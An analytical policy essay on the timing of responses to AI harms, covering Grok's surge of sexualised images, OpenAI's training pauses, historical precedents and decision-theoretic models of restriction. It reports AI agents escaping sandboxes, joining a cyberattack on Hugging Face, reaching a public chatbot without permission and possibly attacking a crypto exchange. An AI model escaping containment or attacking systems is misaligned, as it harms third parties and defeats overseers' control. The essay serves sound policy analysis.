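*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, a 14-fold rise. The New York Times journalists ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, one to detect women and one to judge whether the image was sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million,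 were sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok generated just over 3 million sexualised images of men, women and children over 11 days. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which implies about 23,000 in total. Overall, Grok generated about 190 sexualised images a minute, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

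The centre's estimate is higher partly because it counts people in swimwear or underwear as sexualised. Neither estimate shows whether the people pictured had consented. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-written entry in its incident monitor, calls all 3 million images non-consensual, which the sample cannot show. Still, the true number was clearly very large, and outsiders could see the problem early. By 5 January, AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) had found people in minimal clothing in 53% of more than 20,000 Grok images.

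### The lag at each step

The table counts days from 31 December 2025. Its last column is based on the assumption that the 1.8 million sexualised images of women appeared at a steady 200,000 a day.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Days elapsed | Images by the end of that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 January | AI Forensics publishes its measurements | 5 | 1.2 million |
| 8 January | X limits Grok's image-making to paying users | 8 | 1.8 million |
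| 10 January | Indonesia blocks Grok | 10 | Over 1.8 million |
| 11 January | Malaysia blocks Grok | 11 | Over 1.8 million |
| 14 January | X stops Grok's account from showing real people in revealing clothing | 14 | Over 1.8 million |
| 27 July | An amendment containing an EU ban enters into force | 208 | Unknown |
| 2 December | The EU ban applies | 336 | Unknown |

If X had introduced its 8 January limit three days earlier, when AI Forensics published, it would have prevented about 600,000 of these images, a third of the total. The harm seems to have jumped to a high level after Musk's posts instead of growing as infections do in an epidemic, so each further day of delay added roughly the same amount. Delay in a reactive trigger matters less when harm accumulates this way, but the trigger cannot undo harm that has already occurred. Engadget reported that 29% of the images of children in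 the centre's sample were still online on 15 January.

Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok after the worst of the surge. Ng and Tarigan (2026), in *Malaysia and Indonesia become the first countries to block Musk's chatbot Grok*, report that Malaysia's regulator had already sent notices to X and xAI demanding stronger safeguards, and that the companies' replies relied mainly on users reporting abuse. The regulator described its block as "preventive and proportionate". The block was preventive for images nobody had made yet, though it was reactive to those already in circulation. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation on 12 January. X tightened its rules two days later, but so many governments and victims were complaining at once that it is hard to tell whose complaints prompted the change.

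The new rules also left gaps. Grok's account largely stopped putting women in bikinis but still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and the separate Grok app and website still produced sexual images in private. Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) noted on 19 January that the tool was still operating in the United States with little government intervention.

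#### What the EU banned

The ban covers non-consensual intimate content and child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The text, quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), prohibits selling, deploying or using an AI system that makes realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or of the person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Many of the pictures in the January counts showed women in bikinis, so they might fall outside the ban's wording.

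The ban was a reaction to harm, but it works preventively. Kitson (2026) explains in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that companies may not put such systems on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards, such as measures to detect abuse. A developer therefore has to act before its system harms anyone. The ban also binds every company, while X's January rules applied to one product and X could have withdrawn them at any time.

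If nobody had acted before the ban took effect, 200,000 images a day would have added up to about 67 million by 2 December. Interest would probably have faded long before then, but a law that takes effect eleven months later can do little about a nine-day surge. Eleven months was still quick for EU legislation, because the Commission had proposed the wider amendment in November 2025, before the surge, and legislators could add the ban to it.

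Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Measured from then, the EU's lag looks much longer, at about three years. Grok enormously increased the scale, but it also made the images public and easy to count. Oliver Marsh says in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked the campaign group AlgorithmWatch from researching the wider problem of such images on the platform. A company can delay a reactive trigger by hiding harm, much as a government can by testing fewer people.

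A preventive trigger would have been easy to design in this case. Before releasing the image tool, xAI could have tested whether it would generate a nude image from a photograph of a clothed person. False alarms would have done little damage, because hardly anyone has a legitimate need for fake nude images of strangers. This is one of the clearest cases for acting early when the harm avoided is weighed against the harm of false alarms.

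### A real attack and a near miss at OpenAI

OpenAI stopped work on its most advanced models twice in 2026. In July, AI agents it was testing escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet, and hundreds of them took part in a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July and moved to shut it down. It later acknowledged dozens of other incidents, some affecting government websites in the United States and Australia. The attack surprised OpenAI's officials, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026).

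OpenAI responded in late July by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. It announced the pause on 18 August. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reported that the company's largest planned training run was still on hold then, while smaller runs continued.

OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down. One was the attack, a reactive trigger. The other, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, was early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might meet the company's threshold for critical cybersecurity capability. This was a preventive trigger. It is impossible to know whether OpenAI would have slowed down on that evidence alone.

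The September pause followed a much less serious event. On 20 September, an agent that was not supposed to have internet access managed to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from that day until 1 October. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company promised not to resume until it had confirmed the gap was closed and tested the system further. This pause was slightly shorter than the summer one but broader. Both restricted work inside the company rather than products on sale.

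OpenAI reported no serious harm from the September incident, so by its account the incident was a near miss. That account may be incomplete, because the research firm Transluce AI said it had found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September.

#### Between the two kinds of trigger

A response to a near miss reacts to the failure that occurred and is meant to prevent the larger harm that might have followed. A near miss is stronger evidence than a test result because a safeguard has failed in practice. But the larger harm is still a prediction, so people can disagree about how much the event matters.

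Near misses can also provide a rough probability for disasters that have never happened. If a company has 24 near misses a year, and each has a 1% chance of turning into serious harm, the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.99²⁴, or about 21%. The estimate is only as reliable as the 1% figure, which engineers have to judge from how many other safeguards could still have prevented the harm. A company that records only its accidents would have no failures to count until its first serious accident.

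An escape that does no damage may instead reassure managers that the remaining safeguards work. After enough harmless escapes, managers may stop treating them as warnings, much as governments became desensitised after the first wave of COVID-19. In September, however, OpenAI imposed a broad pause in response to a small incident, probably because the July attack had shown how much worse an escape could be.

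The usual response to a near miss is to repair what failed. OpenAI strengthened its sandboxes after July, but another agent escaped one in September, about a month after the announcement. Kahn takes this as a sign that the improvements were insufficient. They may still have helped, since the September escape was far more limited, but a repair addresses one escape route and the next agent may find another.

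OpenAI then moved towards a more general rule on 28 September, when its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company wants this documentation to approach a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument used in aviation and nuclear power to show that a system is acceptably safe. Under such a rule, training would stop unless someone could justify continuing, even if no new incident had occurred.

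The September pause also led to a faster way to halt a job's model output. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company can now do this within 35 seconds of an order. This nearly eliminates one part of the response lag, but someone still has to notice the problem and decide to give the order.

### Do warning events lead to rules?

OpenAI could pause because its own managers agreed to it. Rules that bind many countries are much harder to obtain, and only some past disasters have led to them.

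| Event | International result | What helped or hindered |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Voluntary safety reviews, no treaty | The damage stayed within the United States |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Two binding conventions within five months | Fallout crossed borders, and an international nuclear agency already existed |
| Discovery of the ozone hole, 1985 | The Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Substitutes for the harmful chemicals were nearly ready |
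| COVID-19, 2020 | A pandemic treaty in 2025, without direct enforcement powers | Rival governments disputed the origin of the virus |

Five conditions seem to account for much of the difference: an existing institution that can bring governments together and draft rules, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, political interests that favour agreement, and a ready remedy.

The two nuclear accidents show how much these conditions matter. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania released very little radiation, but about 140,000 people fled and the American nuclear industry set up its own body to inspect plants. Other governments studied the accident but saw no need for a treaty. Seven years later, fallout from Chernobyl reached much of Europe. The Soviet Union already belonged to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had the engineers and lawyers to draft conventions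 on early warning and assistance. The industry then modeled an international inspection body on the American one created after Three Mile Island.

Governments responded quickly once the ozone hole appeared over Antarctica, but the problem had been known for a decade. Scientists had warned in 1974 that chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy ozone, and industry resisted regulation for ten years. By the time the hole appeared, governments knew what to do and the United Nations had a framework for negotiations. The manufacturer DuPont, a leading opponent of regulation, had alternatives to sell and could now profit from a ban.

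COVID-19 did far more harm but led to a weaker agreement. Countries took more than three years to negotiate the treaty, and the United States stayed out. Severity alone therefore does not explain what governments agree to afterwards. The 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident had the same official severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a voluntary plan.

Four famous cases cannot prove that these five conditions decide the outcome, particularly since the conditions overlap and are easy to find in hindsight. The conditions are still a useful checklist for AI. The Grok images had an obvious source and crossed borders at once, and filters were a simple remedy. The EU had a bill ready, and several governments acted within two weeks, though separately. A failure in financial markets or a power grid might be much harder to trace to a particular model, and the remedy could be unclear. AI also has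 no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency that Washington and Beijing both trust.

#### The case for preparing for a crisis

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British policy institute Chatham House, that durable international rules rarely come from foresight alone and more often follow a systemic failure. Besides Chernobyl, they cite the financial crisis of 2007–08, which led to the Basel III banking standards, and the WannaCry ransomware attacks of 2017, after which governments strengthened their cybersecurity authorities.

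Their explanation is based on incentives. The United States and China both want an advantage in AI, smaller powers want access to it, and companies control most of the information regulators would need. Better summits will not change those interests, but a crisis might, because it makes inaction more damaging than cooperation and gives opponents less time to block a decision. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that crises have often produced bad rules, and conclude that governments should prepare good ones in advance.

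The historical argument is weaker than it looks because it considers only crises that led to rules. A fair test would also count crises that led to no rules and rules that preceded any disaster. The Antarctic Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty were such preventive rules, although neither required governments to restrain an industry already earning large profits. The argument also depends on the crisis being survivable. Countries could learn from Chernobyl because most of Europe was still habitable afterwards, but the first major AI disaster may not be as limited.

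The practical advice is sounder. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend ready-made treaty texts with agreed limits on unacceptable risks, emergency powers with trigger conditions set in advance, and technical ways to shut down models. They also recommend direct lines between rival governments, like those of the Cold War. All of these would be useful after a minor incident as well as a major one, and a country could prepare most of them without waiting for its rivals.

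### Krakovna's lesson from COVID-19

Many researchers expect a "slow takeoff", in which AI transforms the economy over years rather than suddenly. In one definition, world output doubles over a full four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna (2020) used the pandemic to question the common hope that such a gradual change would give society time to learn from weaker systems, act on warning signs and agree that there is a problem.

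Krakovna argues that COVID-19 offered the same three advantages and that most institutions wasted them.

Countries had dealt with SARS, a related coronavirus, in 2003, but they did not adapt its lessons to Covid-19, which people could spread without symptoms. Western governments had at least a month's warning from China, but most did not use it to stock protective equipment or expand testing. In March 2020, many people still dismissed the virus as no worse than flu. Anyone who wanted to act in time had to act before there was a consensus and risk looking hysterical. Krakovna expects that with AI, too, sceptics will seem prudent and people who call for early action will seem to be panicking. She concludes that a slow takeoff may not be much safer than a fast one unless institutions improve.

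One reply to her post is that AI problems may change less than pandemic problems did. As AI systems become more powerful, the damage they can do will change a great deal, but the underlying reasons they pursue the wrong goals may stay much the same. Developers could then study those causes in weak systems and fix them before building strong ones. The reply adds that most institutions took about two months to respond to COVID-19, which was too slow for a virus but would be quick for AI if the warning signs appear years ahead. Developers can also decline to release a dangerous model, an option nobody had with COVID-19.

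Krakovna answers that novelty was not the main problem in 2020. Shortages of protective equipment, for example, were predictable. This is a serious difficulty for the reply that AI problems will stay recognisable, because a government can fail at problems it recognises. OpenAI's experience in 2026 partly supports both positions. The same basic failure, an agent getting out of a sandbox, happened in July and again in September. The problem had stayed recognisable, as the reply predicts, but the company had not solved it by the second time. It did respond faster, and the second incident was smaller.

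In a later review of her post, Krakovna was somewhat more hopeful. She thought governments had generally reacted faster to the Omicron variant than to the original virus, which suggests that institutions can improve with practice. But she noted that Britain and Canada banned travel after Omicron was already spreading at home, when a ban could achieve little. The practice she describes came from repeated waves of the same disease, and the desensitisation that Phillips and colleagues measured shows that repetition can also make governments slower to act.

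Krakovna's argument is about how institutions behave, so it does not depend on AI harm growing like an infection. But it rests on a selective reading of the pandemic. Most governments outside the first badly hit countries imposed strict rules once their neighbours were in trouble, before recording many deaths themselves. The failure she describes was greatest in January and February 2020, when the danger was still distant and preparation was still inexpensive.

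### Making a reaction faster

Governments can shorten the detection, decision and enforcement stages of the response lag.

Incident reporting shortens the time it takes to detect harm. California gives large developers 15 days to report a safety incident, or 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury, while New York's limit will be 72 hours. Under the delay formula, a harm that doubles every three months grows by about 12% in 15 days, which is tolerable, but one that doubles every three days, as COVID-19 did, grows 32-fold. The whole measured surge of Grok images lasted less than 15 days.

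Incident reports are most useful when the public cannot see the harm, as when an agent escapes inside a company's own systems. But California's law defines critical safety incidents mostly by death, injury or other actual damage. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls in a way that raises catastrophic risk, though it is unclear whether an escape like September's would qualify. A duty to report only serious harm gives regulators a reactive trigger, even if developers have had many near misses.

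An agency that receives a report must also be able to act on it. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) observe in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that reporting laws assume the recipient can trace the cause, contain the damage and repair it. They propose a way to find out what a recipient would need to do this.

Planners begin with a wide range of crises instead of trying to predict the most likely ones. Mengesha and colleagues chose four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. Within each class, they varied three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm, giving up to eight combinations per class. They also listed 65 abilities a government might need, such as containing a deployed model or cutting off its computing power. For each scenario, raters judge whether each ability is relevant, whether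 a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also score how well it would work and how much damage it would do to others.

The method is partly a reaction to Britain's experience. An influenza pandemic topped the country's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans did not account for a virus that spread without symptoms. Planning for abilities instead of a single predicted threat should make that kind of mistake less damaging.

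In a pilot, the team rated 13 of the 65 abilities and judged that governments could not improvise 12 of those 13 during a crisis. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 at once. If each of those 12 independently had a 90% chance of being ready, the chance that all would be ready is 0.9¹², or about 28%. Biological scenarios required fewer abilities, some of which existing health and security agencies could provide.

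These results are tentative because the researchers rated the abilities themselves, and each judgement rests on at most two ratings. Their more robust advice is also the easiest to follow. They recommend that governments decide in advance which agency will lead in each type of crisis and check that it has working contacts with AI companies and allied governments. The method does not specify when to use any of these abilities, so a government that followed it would be well equipped but would still need a trigger.

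An automatic rule can remove most of the decision stage. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed support for workers that would start automatically once job losses passed set limits. The trigger would be reactive, because people would already have lost their jobs, and collecting employment figures would add a delay. But legislators would not have to negotiate a rescue package while unemployment was rising. When harm is growing quickly, as it was in March 2020, deciding even a few days sooner can make a large difference.

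Job losses suit this design because people need support whether they lose work to AI or to an ordinary recession. Support can therefore begin before the cause is known, and a false alarm wastes little. An automatic restriction on AI would be harder to justify. Withdrawing a model that thousands of businesses rely on does immediate damage, and it would not prevent further harm if the model was not the cause.

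## The costs of acting too early and too late

Every restriction does some harm, whether or not the danger behind it was real. Once a signal has fired, restricting is worthwhile if

P(harm | signal) × loss avoided > cost of the restriction.

P(harm | signal) is the probability that serious harm is coming, given the signal. The loss avoided is how much harm the restriction would prevent if the harm is coming. The cost includes everything people give up, such as schooling during a lockdown or the work they could have done with a withheld AI model.

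### When most alarms are false

Suppose one AI model in a thousand would cause a disaster if its developer released it without restrictions. A test catches 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. Among 10,000 models, 10 are dangerous, and the test flags 9 of them along with about 500 of the 9,990 harmless ones. Only 9 of the roughly 509 flagged models, or 1.8%, are dangerous, even though the test classifies 95% of all models correctly.

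Whether a developer should act on an alarm that is 98% likely to be false depends on the size of the loss. Suppose holding back a model costs $100 million in lost benefits.

| Loss avoided if the danger is real | Expected benefit of restricting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $18 million | Release |
| $5.7 billion | $100 million | Either |
| $1 trillion | $18 billion | Restrict |

Restricting all 509 flagged models would cost about $51 billion and prevent nine disasters, or $5.7 billion per disaster. That is a bargain if the disasters are large enough, but nearly every restriction, judged on its own, would look like a waste of money.

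A cheaper response lowers the break-even point. If extra filters cost $5 million and work equally well, they are worthwhile for any loss above about $280 million. Mild measures therefore make sense when signals are weak, with severe ones saved for strong signals.

The developer could also give the flagged models a second test. If this test is equally accurate and its errors are unrelated to those of the first, about 8 dangerous models and 25 harmless ones will fail both. The chance that a flagged model is dangerous then rises from under 2% to about 25%. But the second test takes time, and the developer misses two of the ten dangerous models instead of one. Real tests often make the same errors, so the improvement would probably be smaller.

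For AI, the numbers in this calculation are mostly guesses, because nobody knows how accurate the indicators are. Withholding a model can also avoid much less than the full loss, because it may only postpone the disaster if a competitor soon publishes a similar model.

### Irreversible choices and the value of waiting

The rule above treats the decision as now or never, but a decision-maker can often wait and learn more. Waiting is most valuable when one of the choices is irreversible. A government can lift a lockdown, but Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release.

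*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) gave an early formal account of this kind of choice. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* explains the idea with the example of a forest whose owner can preserve it or clear it for farmland. The farmland's value is certain, while the forest may or may not contain something precious, such as useful genetic material, that the owner could not recover after clearing it.

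Suppose that farming yields 60 now and 60 later. The forest yields 20 now and, later, either 200 (with a 40% chance) or 10.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Clear the forest now | 60 + 60 = 120 |
| Preserve it for good | 20 + (0.4 × 200) + (0.6 × 10) = 106 |
| Wait, then decide | 20 + (0.4 × 200) + (0.6 × 60) = 136 |

If the owner had to commit today, clearing would be better. Waiting is better than either commitment because the owner can keep the forest if it proves precious and clear it if it doesn't. The option value is the value of waiting minus the value of the best immediate commitment, here 136 − 120 = 16. The calculation uses only averages, so this benefit doesn't depend on the owner disliking risk.

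Waiting has option value only if someone learns something in the meantime. If nobody studies a forest while its owner waits to clear it for crops, the owner will know no more later than now and will only lose a season's crops. Similarly, a developer that keeps a model on its own servers can publish the weights later, and until then it can watch how people misuse the model and test possible defences. If it neither monitors misuse nor tests defences, the delay has no option value.

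The same reasoning can support delaying a restriction. Some people argue for postponing climate policy because the science is improving and nobody can recover money spent on the wrong controls. The OECD replies that warming continues during the delay and may itself be irreversible. AI rules raise a similar difficulty because a bad law may be hard to repeal.

Option value favours whichever step is easier to undo, whether or not that step is a restriction. In March 2020 it was usually the lockdown, since governments could reopen shops but could not reverse infections or deaths. In AI, a company can undo a limited release more easily than it can withdraw published model weights, and legislators can undo a rule with an expiry date more easily than a permanent ban.

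Even a temporary restriction causes permanent losses. Sunstein (2008) observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs in one direction. A child does not get back a year of missed school. If restricting an AI model delays researchers' discovery of a lifesaving drug by two years, some patients will die before it is available. Irreversibility alone therefore does not justify preventing a harm regardless of the losses that prevention causes.

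Option value may also matter less than more basic disagreements. The OECD describes research on Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, who found that uncertainty justified preserving more forest, but mattered considerably less than questions such as how much the rest of the world benefits from the trees. People who disagree about AI restrictions may likewise differ less over the value of waiting than over how much good or harm they expect AI to do.

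### Two models of how fast to adopt AI

Economists who have applied this reasoning to AI disagree about whether uncertainty should slow its adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may eventually cause a disaster. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to the technology's power, and some sectors cannot switch back.

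When the damage is large, a sector should adopt the new technology if

yearly gain from switching > μ × λ × η × lasting loss if the sector cannot switch back.

Here μ is the probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is, and η is the probability that the sector cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers μ. Adoption should therefore start in the sectors with the least to lose and spread as confidence grows.

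In the numerical example, μ starts at 20%, a disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive if it is coming, and half the sectors cannot switch back. The damage is between one and five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2% a year. The economy should take about 40 years to adopt the new technology fully if it improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

Faster improvement in a technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. A more powerful technology does more damage if it goes wrong, and when most of its benefits lie far in the future, a few years' delay loses only a small share of them. This holds only when the potential damage is large. If the damage would be smaller than the value of what the technology produces, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it sooner.

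In this model, unregulated companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use more heavily in sectors where it could do more harm to the public. If the government cannot vary taxes by sector, it can improve matters by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a disaster has become unlikely.

The long timetable depends heavily on how slowly the danger becomes apparent. If a disaster took two years on average to arrive, instead of 20, the slower-improving technology in the example would reach full adoption after about 12 years. The model also assumes that damage in a sector that cannot switch back lasts forever and grows with the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that faster adoption could be best if regulation can prevent misuse. They assume society is risk-neutral, and they cite work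 by Jones in which the choice between faster growth and a small chance of extinction depends on how much people dislike risk.

#### Learning by using AI

In that model, society learns about the danger at the same speed no matter how many people use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people discover harms by using AI. At full adoption, AI brings a benefit b in each of two periods, but if it is harmful, it also does damage d, which is larger than b. The regulator thinks AI is harmful with probability μ. The more widely people use AI in the first period, the more likely they are to discover any harm, and full adoption is certain to reveal it.

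If the regulator can withdraw AI after the first period, full adoption is worthwhile when

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b > 0,

where δ is the weight given to the second period. The first two terms are the expected result of trying AI. The last is the benefit of continuing to use it if it proves safe.

Suppose the benefit b is 1, the damage d is 3, the probability of harm μ is 35% and the discount factor δ is 0.9. The expected damage in one period is 1.05, slightly more than the benefit, so a regulator that could learn nothing should keep AI out. But a trial loses only 0.05 on average and gives an expected benefit of about 0.59 in the second period, so the regulator should adopt AI at once. If a laboratory could reliably detect the harm, the regulator should wait one period for the results. If people learn only through use and adoption is irreversible, the best choice is about 46% adoption in the first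 period, then full adoption if no harm appears.

Gans compares the best speed of adoption with the best speed if nobody could learn anything. An optimistic regulator is one who already expects the benefits to exceed the damage.

| How people discover harm | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for a pessimist |
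| In a laboratory | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

The two models suit different harms. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary from the journal Economic Policy, gives misinformation, disruption to education and job losses as examples of harms that are hard to assess outside real markets. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether a chatbot writes good essays, but not how pupils, teachers and examiners will behave once everyone has one. Regulators might learn very little about these harms from a long delay before release.

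Gans's argument is much weaker when the danger is an engineered pathogen, because use would reveal the danger only by causing the disaster. His model always gives the regulator a second period in which to respond, but there might not be one after a catastrophe. xAI also didn't need public use to discover what Grok would do with photographs of women, since it could have found out with a few test images.

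A small trial falls between a laboratory test and a full release. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) also compares ways of regulating AI when its risks are uncertain. Gans notes that the paper's model allows testing on a scale so small that it hardly counts as adoption. A release to a few vetted users comes close to this, provided the developer keeps the weights, but such a release reveals less about harms that appear only when millions of people use a system together.

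### Rules before harm or liability after it

A government can also let companies release their products and make them pay for any harm. Courts act only after someone gets hurt, but the prospect of paying gives companies a reason to be careful beforehand. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists four conditions that determine whether liability or safety rules work better.

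| Condition | Liability works better if... | Rules work better if... |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | Companies know more than regulators | Regulators know more than companies |
| Ability to pay | Companies can pay for all the harm | The harm could exceed their assets |
| Chance of a lawsuit | Victims can tell who harmed them | The harm is hard to trace or widely spread |
| Administrative costs | Occasional lawsuits cost less than routine supervision | Routine supervision costs less than lawsuits |

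Shavell's related paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), shows why the middle two conditions matter. A company that faces only liability chooses its spending on safety, x, to minimise

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y),

where p(x) is the probability of an accident, q is the chance that victims sue, h is the harm and y is the company's assets. Suppose that an accident would do $500 billion of harm, the company has $50 billion, and victims have a 50% chance of suing. The company will take as much care as if the accident would do $25 billion of harm, a twentieth of the true figure.

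Courts can correct for a low chance of a lawsuit by raising the damages. As Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2008) explains, if only one injurer in ten has to pay, that one should pay ten times the harm. But a court cannot collect more than a company has, so higher damages do not help with a catastrophe.

Rules work less well when a regulator cannot tell safe companies from dangerous ones. It then has to set one standard based on the average risk, which is too strict for the safe companies and too lax for the dangerous ones. Shavell finds that it is often best to combine a somewhat lower standard for everyone with liability that makes the riskier companies go beyond it. If companies could pay for only a small part of the harm, liability adds nothing, and only the rules reduce the risk.

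These conditions make liability better suited to the Grok images than to catastrophes, because everyone knew which company's system had made the images. Liability works poorly for voice-cloning fraud, where victims may never learn which system the criminal used, and for a biological attack, where the damage could exceed any developer's assets. However, developers know more about their models than regulators do, which makes good rules hard to write. One response is to require developers to share what they know.

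### How much evidence to require

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by Bengio, warns that if AI capabilities leap suddenly, waiting for stronger evidence could make it impossible to reduce the harm. It suggests two ways to ease this "evidence dilemma". A government or company can set up early warning systems that trigger specific measures when new evidence appears, or it can require developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a model, so that a model stays off the market while its safety is uncertain.

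*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, applies the dilemma to research on safeguards. It accepts that precautions based on little evidence are more likely to backfire, but rejects a policy of "observe and mitigate" for severe harms. It proposes that researchers prepare for some risks now and defer others until they know more about the capabilities involved. This avoids spending effort on dangers that may never arise, but it depends on the paper's assumption that AI capability does not usually jump suddenly. If a capability appeared without warning, researchers would have no safeguard ready for a risk they had deferred.

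#### The case for evidence-based policy

When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's AI safety bill SB 1047 in September 2024, he called for rules based on empirical evidence. Members of Congress who opposed the bill had argued that there was little evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, took a related position that year, calling for a high standard of evidence before governments adopted "highly committal" policies and for research on how much risk AI adds beyond that of existing technology.

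In terms of the decision rule, they were asking for a better estimate of the probability of harm before accepting a burdensome restriction. That is reasonable if better evidence will arrive in time and the restriction would be hard to reverse. The argument is weaker against light measures, such as a duty to report accidents.

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a study of how California should govern AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) counts simulations, attempts to break a system's safeguards and the history of other technologies as evidence, along with harms already observed. A preventive trigger can therefore meet its standard of evidence. The report recommends greater transparency, protection for whistleblowers, outside assessment and a system for reporting harm after release. It also advises governments to update their thresholds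 and, if necessary, change what they measure.

#### The pitfalls of waiting

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that too high a standard of evidence can prevent governments from getting the evidence they need. Companies hold much of this evidence and can choose what to reveal. In February 2023, users found that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened them. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had caused it.

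The available evidence also overrepresents harms that are easy to measure or have happened before. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which had flown successfully nine times before it broke apart in 1986. These successes made engineers more willing to neglect warnings, but on their own, nine successes are weak evidence of safety. Even if every flight had a 28% chance of disaster, there would be a 5% chance of nine successes in a row.

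Industries have also used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. A doctor told Congress in 1965 that it should not act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and the physicist Fred Singer made a similar argument against climate policy in 1990. According to Casper and colleagues, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* did not list ties that five of its seventeen authors had to companies. The article later gained a note about several authors' unlisted affiliations.

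These precedents are a good reason to ask who benefits from a delay, but they cannot show whether a particular danger is real. Casper and colleagues chose cases in which the warnings proved right, and a fair comparison would also include warnings that proved wrong. People with a commercial interest can also have a sound argument.

The two sides are closer on what governments should do first. Casper and colleagues list 15 ways to make regulation produce better evidence, and find that governments from Brazil to the United States could do much more. Like Bommasani and colleagues, they want companies to disclose more to governments and the public. The two sides still disagree about what to do while the evidence is weak and the possible loss is very large. Anyone who wants to wait should support disclosure, because waiting has option value only if people learn something in the meantime.

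### Resilience instead of restriction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that anyone can usefully estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. "We have no past data to calibrate our predictions," they write in *AI Snake Oil* (2024). In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that governments should prioritize reducing this uncertainty and rely on resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, as their main protection against catastrophe. They expect that drastic measures to control superintelligent AI would make matters much worse.

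The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* contrasts resilience with nonproliferation, the attempt to keep dangerous AI out of most people's hands. Nonproliferation relies on "a single chokepoint", and if it fails there may be no other defence. Resilience spreads defences across society. According to the Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), resilience measures fall into four kinds: protecting democratic institutions and civil society, building the technical and policy skills that defence requires, taking steps that would help whatever happens with AI, and taking those that make sense as long as people remain in control of it.

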